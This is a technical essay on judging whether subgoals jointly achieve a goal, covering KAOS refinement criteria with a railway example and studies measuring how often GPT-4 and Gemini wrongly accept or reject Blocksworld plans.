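# How reliably language models judge whether subgoals jointly achieve a goal

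## What it takes for subgoals to achieve a goal

Goal decomposition means splitting a goal into smaller goals that someone can pursue one at a time. Engineers decompose goals when they work out what a new system has to do. Artificial intelligence researchers were drawing problems as trees of subproblems by the early 1970s. Today, software agents that run on large language models often begin a task by listing subtasks, then work through them in order.

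A list of subgoals implies a claim that people seldom write out, which is that achieving all the subgoals will achieve the goal. This claim can easily be false. Someone planning a dinner party can set the date, shop and cook, but have no guests because nobody sent the invitations. When the claim is true, the subgoals are jointly sufficient. Engineers can sometimes prove whether a list is sufficient, but many developers of language-model agents ask a model to judge it instead. Measuring how often the model is right requires a definition of the right answer.

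### The KAOS definition

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system should achieve, has such a definition. It comes from KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and others at the universities of Louvain and Oregon began developing around 1990.

A goal in KAOS is a statement of what somebody wants a system to achieve, where the system includes the people and devices around the software. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of keeping train doors closed while the train is moving, which requires the control software, sensors and door mechanism to cooperate. A subgoal is a goal that serves a higher one. A refinement, or decomposition, is a set of subgoals proposed as a way to achieve a parent goal. Engineers keep refining until each goal at the bottom of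 the tree can be assigned to a single agent (a program, device or person).

An argument from subgoals to a goal may use domain assumptions, which are statements about how the world behaves. An example is "A train is moving if and only if its speed is not zero." Domain assumptions are descriptions, so the people involved can't weaken them or trade them for others, as they can with goals, which express wishes.

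Write G for the parent goal, G1 to Gn for the subgoals and Dom for the domain assumptions. The refinement is correct when all of these hold:

- Completeness: G1, …, Gn, Dom ⊨ G. In every possible course of events in which the subgoals and the domain assumptions hold, the goal holds as well.
- Consistency: G1, …, Gn, Dom ⊭ false. At least one possible course of events satisfies the subgoals and the domain assumptions together.
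- Minimality: for each subgoal Gi, the other subgoals and Dom ⊭ G. Drop any one subgoal and the rest no longer guarantee the goal.

⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail". *Early Verification and Validation of Mission Critical Systems* (Ponsard, Massonet and colleagues, 2004) credits the definition to *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996).

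KAOS calls joint sufficiency "completeness". A single counterexample is enough to refute it. A counterexample is any possible course of events, even an unlikely one, in which every subgoal is achieved but the parent goal is not.

Requiring consistency rules out sets of subgoals that entail the goal only because they contradict each other. No course of events satisfies contradictory subgoals, so none can satisfy them and still fail the goal, and the set trivially entails every goal. For example, "the signal always shows go" and "the signal never shows go" together entail that the train arrives, and also that it never arrives. Minimality matters less for safety, since a set with a superfluous subgoal still achieves its goal and only adds work.

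All this applies to goals that are either clearly met or clearly not. Many goals in real projects, such as "Serve more passengers", have no definite point at which they are met, and engineers usually ask only whether the subgoals contribute enough to them. Goals that must be met "in at least 95% of cases" are also awkward, and van Lamsweerde notes in *From Worlds to Machines* that little support exists for reasoning about them.

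Sufficiency is a property of the whole set of subgoals, so asking whether each subgoal helps does not test it. Checking the subgoals one by one will not reveal that one is missing. Van Lamsweerde first describes refinement loosely, saying that satisfying the subgoals "contributes to" satisfying the parent. Van Lamsweerde gives the entailment conditions later, when discussing checking, and notes that missing subgoals leave the requirements incomplete.

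The verdict also depends on what Dom includes. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car whose software releases the handbrake. The requirement is that the brake comes off when the engine speed rises, but the software has no direct access to the engine or the brake. It reads one variable from a sensor and sets another that goes to an actuator, so its specification can only require it to set the brake variable to "off" whenever the engine variable reads "up". The requirement follows from this specification if Dom includes the assumptions that the engine variable reads "up" exactly when the engine speed rises and that the brake is off exactly when the brake variable is "off". If either assumption is missing, the requirement no longer follows.

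The higher-level goal is that the brake comes off exactly when the driver wants to set off. Deriving it requires further assumptions, including that the engine speed rises exactly when somebody presses the accelerator. This assumption is false on a hot day, when the air conditioning also raises the engine speed. The brake then comes off while the driver is parked, even though the derivation is still valid.

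A more serious case, which van Lamsweerde takes from the software engineer Michael Jackson, is an Airbus A320 that landed in the rain at Warsaw. The incident may have resulted from an unstated assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false when the aircraft is aquaplaning. So a proof of completeness doesn't show that its assumptions are true, and someone who knows the domain has to check them separately.

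### The train that never arrives

The standard worked example comes from van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a tutorial of 2001. A railway line consists of numbered blocks, and a signal guards the entrance to each block. The parent goal is that a train on any block eventually reaches the next one:

On(b) ⇒ ◇ On(b+1)

On(b) means that the train is on block b. The diamond means "now or at some later moment", and the double arrow means that the conditional holds at every moment, not just at the start. Two subgoals come to mind.

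- The signal subgoal: whenever the train is on a block, the signal into the next block eventually shows go. On(b) ⇒ ◇ Go(b+1)
- The moving subgoal: whenever the train is on a block and the signal ahead shows go, the train eventually reaches the next block. On(b) ∧ Go(b+1) ⇒ ◇ On(b+1)

Most people would probably sign this off. The signal will change, and when it changes the train will go. Yet the set is incomplete.

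Suppose the train is on block 4 and the signal into block 5 shows stop. The train rolls back onto block 3, and then the signal changes to go. Both subgoals hold, even though the train is not on block 5. The signal subgoal holds for block 4 because it requires only that the signal change, wherever the train is at the time. The moving subgoal holds because the train was never on block 4 with a go signal ahead of it.

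If the subgoals concern only this one pair of blocks, the story can stop there. Van Lamsweerde's formulas cover every block, though, and that makes the counterexample slightly harder to build. A train that stays on block 3 will get a go signal into block 4 and will have to move up again. To break the parent goal for good it must shuttle, with the signal into block 5 showing go only while the train is away:

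| Moment | Train is on | Signal into block 4 | Signal into block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | block 4 | stop | stop |
| 2 | block 3 | go | go |
| 3 | block 4 | stop | stop |
| 4 | block 3 | go | go |

and so on forever. Every time the train is on block 4, the signal ahead later shows go. Every time it is on block 3 with a go signal ahead, it later reaches block 4. Both subgoals hold at every moment and for every block, and the train never gets to block 5.

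Trains do not behave like this, one wants to object. Quite so, and "trains do not roll backwards" is a domain assumption that nobody had written down. Put a suitably exact version of it into Dom and the two subgoals are sufficient after all. Leave it out and they are not. The other remedy is to make it somebody's job, which is what van Lamsweerde does by adding a third subgoal:

- The waiting subgoal: a train on a block stays on that block unless it is on the next one. On(b) ⇒ On(b) W On(b+1)

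The operator W means "always from now on, unless". It allows the train to wait forever, so the waiting subgoal alone doesn't guarantee that the train ever moves.

Together, the three subgoals imply the parent goal. Van Lamsweerde proves this in eleven lines by considering two cases. Whenever the train is on block b, the waiting subgoal implies that it either stays there until it reaches b+1 or stays there forever. If it reaches b+1, the parent goal is met. If it stays on b forever, the signal subgoal guarantees that the signal ahead will show go at some moment while the train is still on b. The moving subgoal then implies that the train eventually reaches b+1.

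The argument depends on the words "still on b". Without the waiting subgoal, we know only that the train is on block b now and that the signal will show go at some time. It does not follow that the train will ever be on b while the signal shows go, and in the shuttle history it never is.

The other conditions are easy to check by hand. The refinement is minimal because the goal can fail if any subgoal is removed. Without the signal subgoal, the train may wait at a stop signal forever, and without the moving subgoal, it may not move even when the signal shows go. The shuttle example shows what can happen without the waiting subgoal. The refinement is also consistent, since a train that goes round a circular line and gets a go signal at each block satisfies all three subgoals.

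### Three ways to check a refinement

The railway block example is simple enough to check by hand. For larger models, van Lamsweerde (2007) described three kinds of tool, all of which require the goals and domain assumptions to be written in temporal logic, the notation that uses diamond symbols.

An engineer can give the subgoals and assumptions to a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of the parent goal. (Proof assistants such as Lean are related tools.) If the prover finds a proof, the subgoals and assumptions are enough to achieve the goal as formally described. This is because a theorem prover is a sound checker, which means it never accepts an item that is invalid under the formal description it works from. Van Lamsweerde calls this the heavyweight approach. Running the prover takes an expert, and when verification fails, the engineer gets little indication of why. A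 subgoal may be missing, or the prover may need more help.

The library of refinement patterns in Darimont and van Lamsweerde's paper avoids most of that labour. A pattern is a refinement with letters in place of particular conditions. Somebody proves it correct once, with a theorem prover, and any engineer whose goals fit the pattern can then reuse the proof by replacing the letters with their own conditions. The train example fits a pattern called decomposition by case. To show that P eventually leads to Q, it is enough to show that P eventually leads to R, that P and R together eventually lead to Q, and that P persists unless Q comes about. If an engineer has written only the signal subgoal and the moving subgoal, these fill two of the pattern's three places, and the empty place shows which subgoal is missing.

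Small differences in wording decide which pattern applies. In decomposition by milestone, it is enough to have one subgoal in which P eventually leads to R and another in which R eventually leads to Q. The first attempt at the train refinement resembles this pattern, but it would fit only if the moving subgoal were strengthened so that a go signal into block 5 brings the train to block 5 wherever the train is, and a driver could not guarantee this.

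Other patterns apply when an agent cannot observe a condition. They replace the real condition with a measured one and add the subgoal that the measurement is accurate, as in the handbrake case. Van Lamsweerde remarks that engineers often overlook such accuracy goals, and that major failures may result when these goals are not met.

Matching a refinement to a proved pattern in the library is as good as proving it. But the library may not cover every correct refinement, so the engineer can't conclude anything about one that matches no pattern.

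The remaining approach is to search for a counterexample directly. A refinement is incomplete exactly when some history satisfies this formula:

G1 ∧ … ∧ Gn ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

The engineer picks a few concrete objects, such as one train and a handful of blocks, and sets a maximum length for the history. A program translates the formula into true-or-false variables and passes it to a SAT solver, which looks for an assignment that makes the formula true. Any solution can be translated back into a readable history. Van Lamsweerde shows the output of one such tool, FAUST, on the incomplete train refinement. In that output, the train goes back to the previous block, which makes the missing subgoal fairly obvious.

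Ponsard and colleagues, who describe FAUST, give another example from one level further down, where engineers turn goals into rules for single operations. The goal is that the doors stay closed while the train moves. They write that most analysts would restrict the two operations that could violate this goal, so that the train may start only with its doors closed and the doors may open only when the train is standing. Both rules are relevant and sensible, but FAUST found a two-state history that follows them and still violates the goal. In the first state, the train is standing with its doors closed, so both operations are allowed. They happen at the same instant, and in the second state the train is moving with its doors open.

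Even in 2004, searches like these often took seconds and rarely minutes. But they cover only histories up to a certain length and with a certain number of objects. In van Lamsweerde's words, a bounded universe can "show the presence of bugs in a goal model, not their absence". Ponsard and colleagues put the word "proved" in quotation marks when a search finds no counterexample. They also warn that if the model contains a counter that must increase forever, such as an odometer, no bounded history can satisfy the model. The search will then find no counterexample to any refinement of that model, however bad.

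(Their formula for checking minimality looks like a slip, incidentally. It describes a history in which the goal holds and some subgoal fails, and such histories exist for plenty of refinements that contain a useless subgoal. What one needs, for each subgoal, is a history in which the others hold and the goal fails.)

None of the three tools can check the formalization, the translation of goals and assumptions from ordinary language into logic. For example, someone has to decide what On(b) means, including whether a train that straddles two blocks is on both or neither. A proof can be valid even if it uses the wrong definition. Van Lamsweerde credits Jackson with insisting that engineers write such definitions down, and considers this step often neglected.

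Formalization also takes a lot of work, and most projects do without it. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) reports that a spin-off company of the University of Louvain had applied KAOS in about 20 industrial projects, most of them without any formal analysis. The models in seven of these projects contained between 56 and 640 goals. The engineers did use the refinement patterns informally, as a checklist, and van Lamsweerde found that this helped them notice missing goals. So even among the people who invented the formal test, someone usually judged a refinement by reading it.

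### Entailment as a reader judges it

A person reading a refinement may well be answering a different question from the one a theorem prover answers. Researchers on language processing have studied the reader's question as textual entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined it for a competition between computer programs in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). One text entails another if people would typically infer the meaning of the second from the first, given shared background knowledge. Annotators were told to count an inference as true if it was very probable but not completely certain.

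One of their examples concerns a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The annotators marked this as entailing that the cardinal died in 1993, although he could have been wounded in the shootout and died of his wounds in 1994. For a program that answers questions about the news, this is surely the sensible choice. In the KAOS test, however, a history in which the cardinal dies in 1994 would count as a counterexample unless some domain assumption ruled it out.

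The two standards also differ on the train refinement. "The signal will change, and when it does a waiting train moves on" makes it very probable that the train arrives, and a reader who knows that trains do not roll backwards and forwards forever has good reason to conclude that it will. The two subgoals are therefore probably enough for textual entailment, but they do not meet the KAOS standard as long as that knowledge is missing from Dom.

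Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, compare the reader's notion of entailment with strict implication, where it is impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. They find that each can hold without the other. Readers infer from "most of the passengers survived" that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. A set of axioms strictly implies every theorem derivable from it, but no ordinary reader would say that the axioms "entail" a theorem whose proof is a major intellectual achievement. They settle on a definition under which a text entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would typically be justified in inferring the hypothesis from it.

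This suggests two kinds of mistake in judging subgoals. Someone who judges as a reader will tend to accept sets that work in all the normal cases but fail in unusual ones, and may reject sets that are sufficient when it takes a long argument to see why.

Korman and colleagues also describe textual entailment as nonmonotonic and nontransitive, and both properties matter for goals. Nonmonotonic means that a further premise can undo a conclusion. For example, a reader who learns that a train faces a go signal infers that it will move off, but withdraws the inference on learning that the driver has fainted. Under strict entailment, subgoals that entail a goal still entail it whatever else is added, though the addition may make the set inconsistent or make a subgoal superfluous.

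If a relation is nontransitive, a chain of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Goal models chain refinements together, often several levels deep. If every refinement in a tree is complete in the KAOS sense, the bottom goals and the domain assumptions together entail the top goal. If the steps are only very probable, the top goal is no longer guaranteed. For example, if ten steps each hold with 95% probability, independently of one another, all ten hold only about 60% of the time.

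The question "would these subgoals achieve the goal?" has at least two reasonable readings, a strict, logical one and an everyday one. A language model that learned from human writing could easily answer the everyday question when somebody meant the strict one. The ambiguity also affects the answer key. Answers from a sound checker follow the strict reading, while answers from people probably follow something closer to the everyday one, and people disagree among themselves about sufficiency.

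### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

In this field, a judge is a language model asked whether a plan, a refinement or an argument is adequate. It can make two kinds of error, which a single accuracy figure does not distinguish. Here are invented results for a judge that assessed 200 refinements.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient refinements | 108 | 12 | 120 |
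| Insufficient refinements | 28 | 52 | 80 |

The wrong acceptance rate is the share of inadequate items that the judge accepts, here 28 out of 80, or 35%. The wrong rejection rate is the share of adequate items that the judge rejects, here 12 out of 120, or 10%. The judge's overall accuracy is 80%, even though it accepts more than a third of the inadequate items. A judge that accepted every item would have an accuracy of 60% on the same set, with a wrong acceptance rate of 100% and a wrong rejection rate of zero.

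Wrongly rejecting a refinement makes somebody spend time repairing something that was fine, while wrongly accepting one leaves a subgoal missing, and the people who build the system will achieve everything on the list before they find out. Van Lamsweerde cites an estimate by the software engineer Barry Boehm that correcting a requirements error late can cost up to 200 times as much as correcting it during requirements engineering.

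The probability that an accepted refinement is insufficient depends on the share of insufficient refinements among those the judge receives, so neither rate gives it. In the table, the judge accepts 136 refinements, of which 28 (about 21%) are insufficient. Suppose the same judge, with the same two rates, reviews proposals from an agent that produces 800 insufficient refinements in every 1,000. It would accept 280 of those and 180 of the 200 sufficient ones, so about 61% of the refinements it accepted would be insufficient.

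Most papers treat "this is adequate" as the positive answer, so they call the wrong acceptance rate the "false positive rate" and the wrong rejection rate the "false negative rate". The meanings reverse when researchers ask a model to look for flaws and treat "I found a flaw" as the positive answer. A false positive is then a complaint about a sound refinement, which is a wrong rejection.

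## GPT-4 judging plans in Blocksworld

In automated planning, a plan is an ordered list of actions. Calling a plan valid means claiming that carrying out the whole list will achieve the goal, which is much like the claim behind a refinement. Plans suit experiments on judges because a short program can work out the right verdict. Researchers at Arizona State University used them in two studies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the results still matter for method because the two studies tested the same model on the same puzzle and found wrong acceptance rates of 84% and 19%.

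### A world with four actions

Blocksworld is a puzzle with a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. Each problem gives a starting arrangement and some goal conditions, such as "the red block is on the orange block". Each of the four actions has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

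| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x | all three preconditions |
| Put down x | the hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | both preconditions |
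| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear | all three preconditions |

An action changes only the facts mentioned in its effects. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the goal conditions hold after the last action. An invalid plan is either inexecutable, because some action's preconditions do not hold when it is reached, or executable but unsuccessful, because every action can be executed but the goal conditions do not all hold at the end.

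Researchers usually write such rules in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and check plans with a program called VAL. VAL simulates the plan, updating the facts after each action. It reports the first unmet precondition or, if there is none, any goal condition that is false at the end. VAL is sound, and both studies used its results as the correct answers.

### GPT-4 as planner and judge

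Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, used GPT-4 as both planner and judge. The planner received the rules in English, a solved example and a new problem, and wrote a plan. In a separate query, the judge received the rules, the problem and the plan, and had to give a verdict and explain any fault it found. If the judge rejected the plan, its criticism went back to the planner, which tried again. A run ended when the judge accepted a plan or after 15 rounds.

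*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025), a later paper by the same group, includes a complete run in its appendix. At the start, the orange block is on the yellow block, yellow is on red, and red and blue are on the table. The goal is a tower with yellow on blue, blue on red and red on orange. Ten actions are enough to take the old tower apart and then build the new one from the bottom up.

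GPT-4's first plan fails at its ninth action, which picks up the red block while the blue one is on top of it. The judge rejected the plan but incorrectly identified the seventh action as the error, stating that blue was on yellow when it was on red. The second plan tries to put orange on red, where blue already is. The judge rejected this plan too, and gave the right reason. The third plan puts orange on blue, and yellow on orange. Every action in it is possible, but two of the three goal conditions are false at the end. The judge accepted this plan, which ended the run.

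Valmeekam and colleagues ran this loop on 100 random problems and compared the judge's verdict on each run's final plan with VAL's.

| Final plan | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Invalid | 38 | 7 | 45 |

GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 plans correctly. A judge that accepted every plan would have been right about 55. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans (84%) and wrongly rejected 1 of the 55 valid plans (2%). Of the 92 plans it accepted, 54 (59%) were valid.

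### Five hundred separate verdicts

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge outside the loop, where no further plan depended on its verdict. For each of 100 Blocksworld problems, they asked it to judge each of five plans: a correct one, one that couldn't be executed, one that could be executed but didn't reach the goal, a random one, and one that GPT-4 had generated.

This time the judge accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15%). Of the 195 plans it accepted, 131 (67%) were valid.

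(The published figures don't quite fit together. With 64 and 24 errors, the judge would have been right about 412 of the 500 plans, or 82%, but the paper gives 359, or 72%. The appendix, which breaks the verdicts down by kind of plan, has only 49 wrong acceptances, which would make the rate 14%. Either way, it is far below 84%.)

The breakdown is more informative than the total. Its last column counts the invalid plans for which the judge also identified the actual fault.

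| Kind of plan | Number | Accepted | Fault correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 78 | |
| Inexecutable | 100 | 30 | 8 |
| Misses the goal | 100 | 2 | 12 |
| Random | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| By GPT-4, valid | 55 | 53 | |
| By GPT-4, inexecutable | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| By GPT-4, misses the goal | 5 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4 never accepted a random plan, but it accepted 17 (38%) of the 45 invalid plans it had written itself. The rate of wrong acceptances therefore depends heavily on which invalid plans the test includes. Including a hundred random plans lowers the rate, although nobody uses a judge to catch random plans in practice.

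GPT-4 also accepted its own valid plans more often (53 of 55) than the correct plans in the first row (78 of 100). This could be because GPT-4 solves the easier problems, whose plans are easier to check. But it may also be biased toward its own way of reasoning. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such bias in a study of 37 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or related models more often, but accepted wrong answers from unrelated models slightly less often.

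### How the stopping rule produced 84%

Most of the gap between 84% and 19% comes from which verdicts the researchers counted. Suppose the planner writes four invalid plans in a row, and the judge rejects the first three and accepts the fourth. The judge was right three times out of four. But the run stops at the fourth plan, so a study that scores only final plans counts the wrong acceptance and omits the three correct rejections.

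A run ends with an invalid plan only if the judge wrongly accepts the plan or the run reaches the round limit. If few runs reach the limit, nearly every invalid final plan is one the judge wrongly accepted, however good the judge is.

A hypothetical judge accepts 90% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones. It works with a planner whose plans are valid 40% of the time, independently in each round. Each round has a 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% chance of ending the run with a valid plan and a 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% chance of ending it with an invalid one. Otherwise the judge rejects the plan and the run continues. After 15 rounds, fewer than one run in a thousand is still going. About one run in seven has ended with an invalid plan, and the judge accepted nearly all of these plans. The judge's wrong acceptance rate is above 99% when measured only on final plans, although it accepts 10% of invalid plans overall.

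The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often the judge accepted invalid plans in the 2023 experiment. Valmeekam and colleagues report an average of 3.48 rounds per run, or about 348 plans in total, so the judge must have rejected about 248 plans before the final ones. If all 248 were invalid, the judge saw about 293 invalid plans and accepted 38, or 13%. If half of the 248 were valid, the rate was about 22%. Both estimates are close to the rate from the separate verdicts.

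The stopping rule also hides wrong rejections, because when the judge rejects a valid plan in round two, the planner replaces it and the mistake is not counted. The loop's wrong rejection rate of 2% is therefore too low, and its wrong acceptance rate of 84% is too high. This probably explains why the same group blamed wrong acceptances in 2023 and mainly wrong rejections in 2025.

The two experiments may share some plans. The later paper grew out of the earlier work, and its 100 plans by GPT-4 split into 55 valid and 45 invalid, as did the final plans in the earlier study. If they are the same plans, asking GPT-4 again with a differently worded prompt reduced its wrong acceptances from 38 to 17. In that case, 17 out of 45 would overstate how often GPT-4 accepts its own invalid plans, because it had already accepted most of these once.

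The loop's results are still useful to someone who has to act on its output, because they show what share of the accepted plans were valid (59%). The 67% from the separate verdicts is less useful because it depends on the mix of plans the researchers chose, only 31% of which were valid.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) contains a formula that connects the two kinds of measurement. Let p be the chance that the planner writes a valid plan, t the share of valid plans that the judge accepts, and f the wrong acceptance rate. If the planner starts afresh each time until the judge accepts something, the share of accepted plans that are valid is:

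tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

More rounds make the judge more likely to accept a plan, but they don't raise this share. Lu and colleagues use the same limit, and it predicted the gains from resampling well in their experiments. GPT-4 alone solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems, and the formula gives 75% with the rates from the separate verdicts.

The real loop reached only 59%. One likely reason is that problems differ in difficulty. When the planner cannot solve a problem, any plan the judge accepts is invalid. The planner also adapts to the judge's criticism instead of starting afresh. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, warn that a checker that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate wrong acceptances when a generator searches against it. The run with the orange block may be a small example of this, since the planner removed the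 fault that the judge had pointed out but produced a plan with a fault that the judge missed.

### What the judge did to the whole system

Stechly and colleagues tested complete systems on 100 problems each from Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, the Game of 24 and graph colouring. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with different words. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The table shows the percentage of problems each system solved.

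| | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Sound checker, yes or no | Sound checker, first error | Resampling, 15 tries | Resampling, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |

Blocksworld was the only puzzle in which GPT-4's self-criticism helped. In graph colouring, it made the results much worse because GPT-4 rejected most correct answers. When its verdicts were assessed separately, it rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. If it happened to find a right answer, it usually rejected that too and kept revising, and after 15 rounds its last attempt became its final answer. It often cited connections that did not exist, typically claiming that two points of the same colour were connected.

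A sound checker accepts the first valid answer it receives and never accepts an invalid one, so a system that uses it does at least as well as a single attempt. The system fails only when the model produces no valid answer within the limit.

For the resampling columns, the researchers gave GPT-4 no feedback and no record of earlier attempts. They repeated the same question until the sound checker accepted an answer or the tries ran out. This kept most of the gain, and in graph colouring it did slightly better than any kind of feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes largely from having many guesses and a sound checker, and they recommend this design, known as LLM-Modulo.

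Their conclusion fits Blocksworld less well than the other puzzles. In Blocksworld, 15 tries raised the score from 40% to 68%, while telling the planner about its first error raised it to 87%, so the content of the feedback seems to have helped. The samples are small, though, and yes-or-no feedback from VAL gave 60% here but 74% on 50 problems in the 2023 study.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict helped unevenly. In the Game of 24 it raised the judge's accuracy from 87% to 99% and the system's score from 3% to 32%. In Blocksworld, wrong acceptances fell from 64 to 26, but wrong rejections rose from 24 to 37, and the system solved 53% of the problems instead of 55%. In graph colouring, the judge still rejected 71 of the 118 valid answers, and the system solved nothing at all. (Later work got better results from self-criticism by having the model check the plan one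 action at a time.)

### The same puzzle under other names

Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as the table of four actions but renames the actions and conditions. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". The hand causes a block "pain" instead of holding it, and a block "craves" another block instead of being on it. The prompt states every precondition and effect in these terms. The renaming doesn't affect VAL, which uses the words only as labels.

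GPT-4 was much worse at recognizing valid plans in this version than in ordinary Blocksworld, wrongly rejecting 100 of 103 compared with 24 of 155. It accepted only five of the 500 plans, three of which were valid. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem because most of the plans were invalid. GPT-4 judged 398 plans correctly, but rejecting every plan would have been correct for 397.

GPT-4 was probably not just applying the stated rules in ordinary Blocksworld either, because the names should not have mattered if it had been. It must have relied partly on what it had learned about blocks, hands and towers. The results for different kinds of plan also suggest this. GPT-4 rejected 98 of the 100 plans that ran but missed the goal, yet it identified that problem in only 12 cases, so most of those rejections were right for the wrong reason. It had some ability to tell whether a plan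 looked right, but the explanations it then produced were often false.

This inference has limits, because a single mistake is enough to reject a valid plan. A judge that checks the actions in order but wrongly faults each one 30% of the time would reject about 97% of valid ten-action plans, which is the rate GPT-4 reached in Mystery Blocksworld. The result is therefore compatible with a judge that usually follows the rules but makes occasional errors because the words are confusing. The transcripts contain such errors. In one, GPT-4 marks "province object b" as missing from the starting facts, although the prompt lists it. The associations of words such as "pain" and "harmony" may also cause more errors than meaningless labels would.

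Newer renaming experiments test how well models write plans rather than how well they judge them. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens, in stages. The open model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% of the problems with the ordinary names and 40% with every name replaced.

The strongest models depend much less on names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 much harder tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the tasks with ordinary names and none with random ones. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 245 to 231. Gemini may have done so well partly because it often recognized the disguised Blocksworld from its structure,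 as its written reasoning showed, but it also lost very few tasks in domains it did not recognize. Judging has probably improved as well, though a model's score at writing plans doesn't measure how often it accepts bad ones.

### Every rule is given

A plan can be written as a refinement whose parent goal is the set of goal conditions. The subgoals are "do the first action first", "do the second action second" and so on. The domain assumptions are the starting state and the rules for the actions. The plan is valid exactly when the subgoals and the assumptions together guarantee the parent goal.

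This refinement is unusually easy to check, however. The starting state and the actions allow only one course of events, so the judge can follow it to the end and see whether the goal holds, without searching for a counterexample among all the histories that the subgoals allow. The rules also determine what happens to everything an action doesn't touch. A block stays where it is until the hand moves it, so an author can't forget to require this, whereas the railway refinement needed an extra subgoal to keep the train on its block of track.

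A missing assumption or an everyday reading of the question therefore cannot explain GPT-4's mistakes. The prompt contained everything needed to find the answer, and the strict answer and the sensible answer are the same. In most real refinements, the domain assumptions are incomplete, so the judge has to supply some of them from general knowledge. The reliance on familiar words that lowered GPT-4's accuracy in Mystery Blocksworld could then be useful, since it is how a reader notices that the dinner party has no guests. It can also lead a judge to fill in a missing assumption without noticing, as with the train.

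## Judging a plan one action at a time

GPT-4 judged whole plans. A model can also be prompted to check a plan as VAL does, one action at a time, writing down each step. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested such a prompt. The paper appeared in December 2025, but the models date from October 2024, and most of the experiments use Gemini 1.5 Pro.

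### The procedure

The loop is the same as in the GPT-4 studies, except that it ends after at most ten revisions. The judging prompt contains the rules in PDDL, the problem and the plan. For each action, the model has to:

1. take the action's preconditions from the rules,
2. check whether they hold in the current state,
3. apply the action and write out the resulting state.

It then ends with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. In some runs the model judges each plan five times and the majority verdict counts. Writing out the state probably helps a good deal, because the model can look up where a block is instead of working it out from all the earlier actions. However, the study doesn't test this step separately.

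The appendix shows a run with five blocks. At the start, block 5 is on 2, 2 is on 1, 1 is on 4, and blocks 4 and 3 are on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5 and 1 on 4. The first plan fails at its ninth action, which picks up block 2 while block 3 is on top of it. The judge identified this action and gave the right reason, but it also wrongly wrote that block 2 was not on the table, although the fourth action had put it there.

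The second and third plans fail too, and the judge located both faults correctly. The fourth plan is valid, although its last two actions only lift block 1 off block 4 and put it back. While checking this plan, the judge wrote down a state in which block 3 is both clear and not clear, but such mistakes did not lead to a wrong verdict in this run.

### Results for Gemini 1.5 Pro

The table shows the percentage of problems whose final plan was valid according to VAL. These scores measure the performance of the whole loop, not the judge's error rate. The last column divides the improvement from self-criticism by the improvement from a sound checker.

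| | No criticism | Self-criticism | Sound checker | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks, one verdict | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks, five votes | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 95% |
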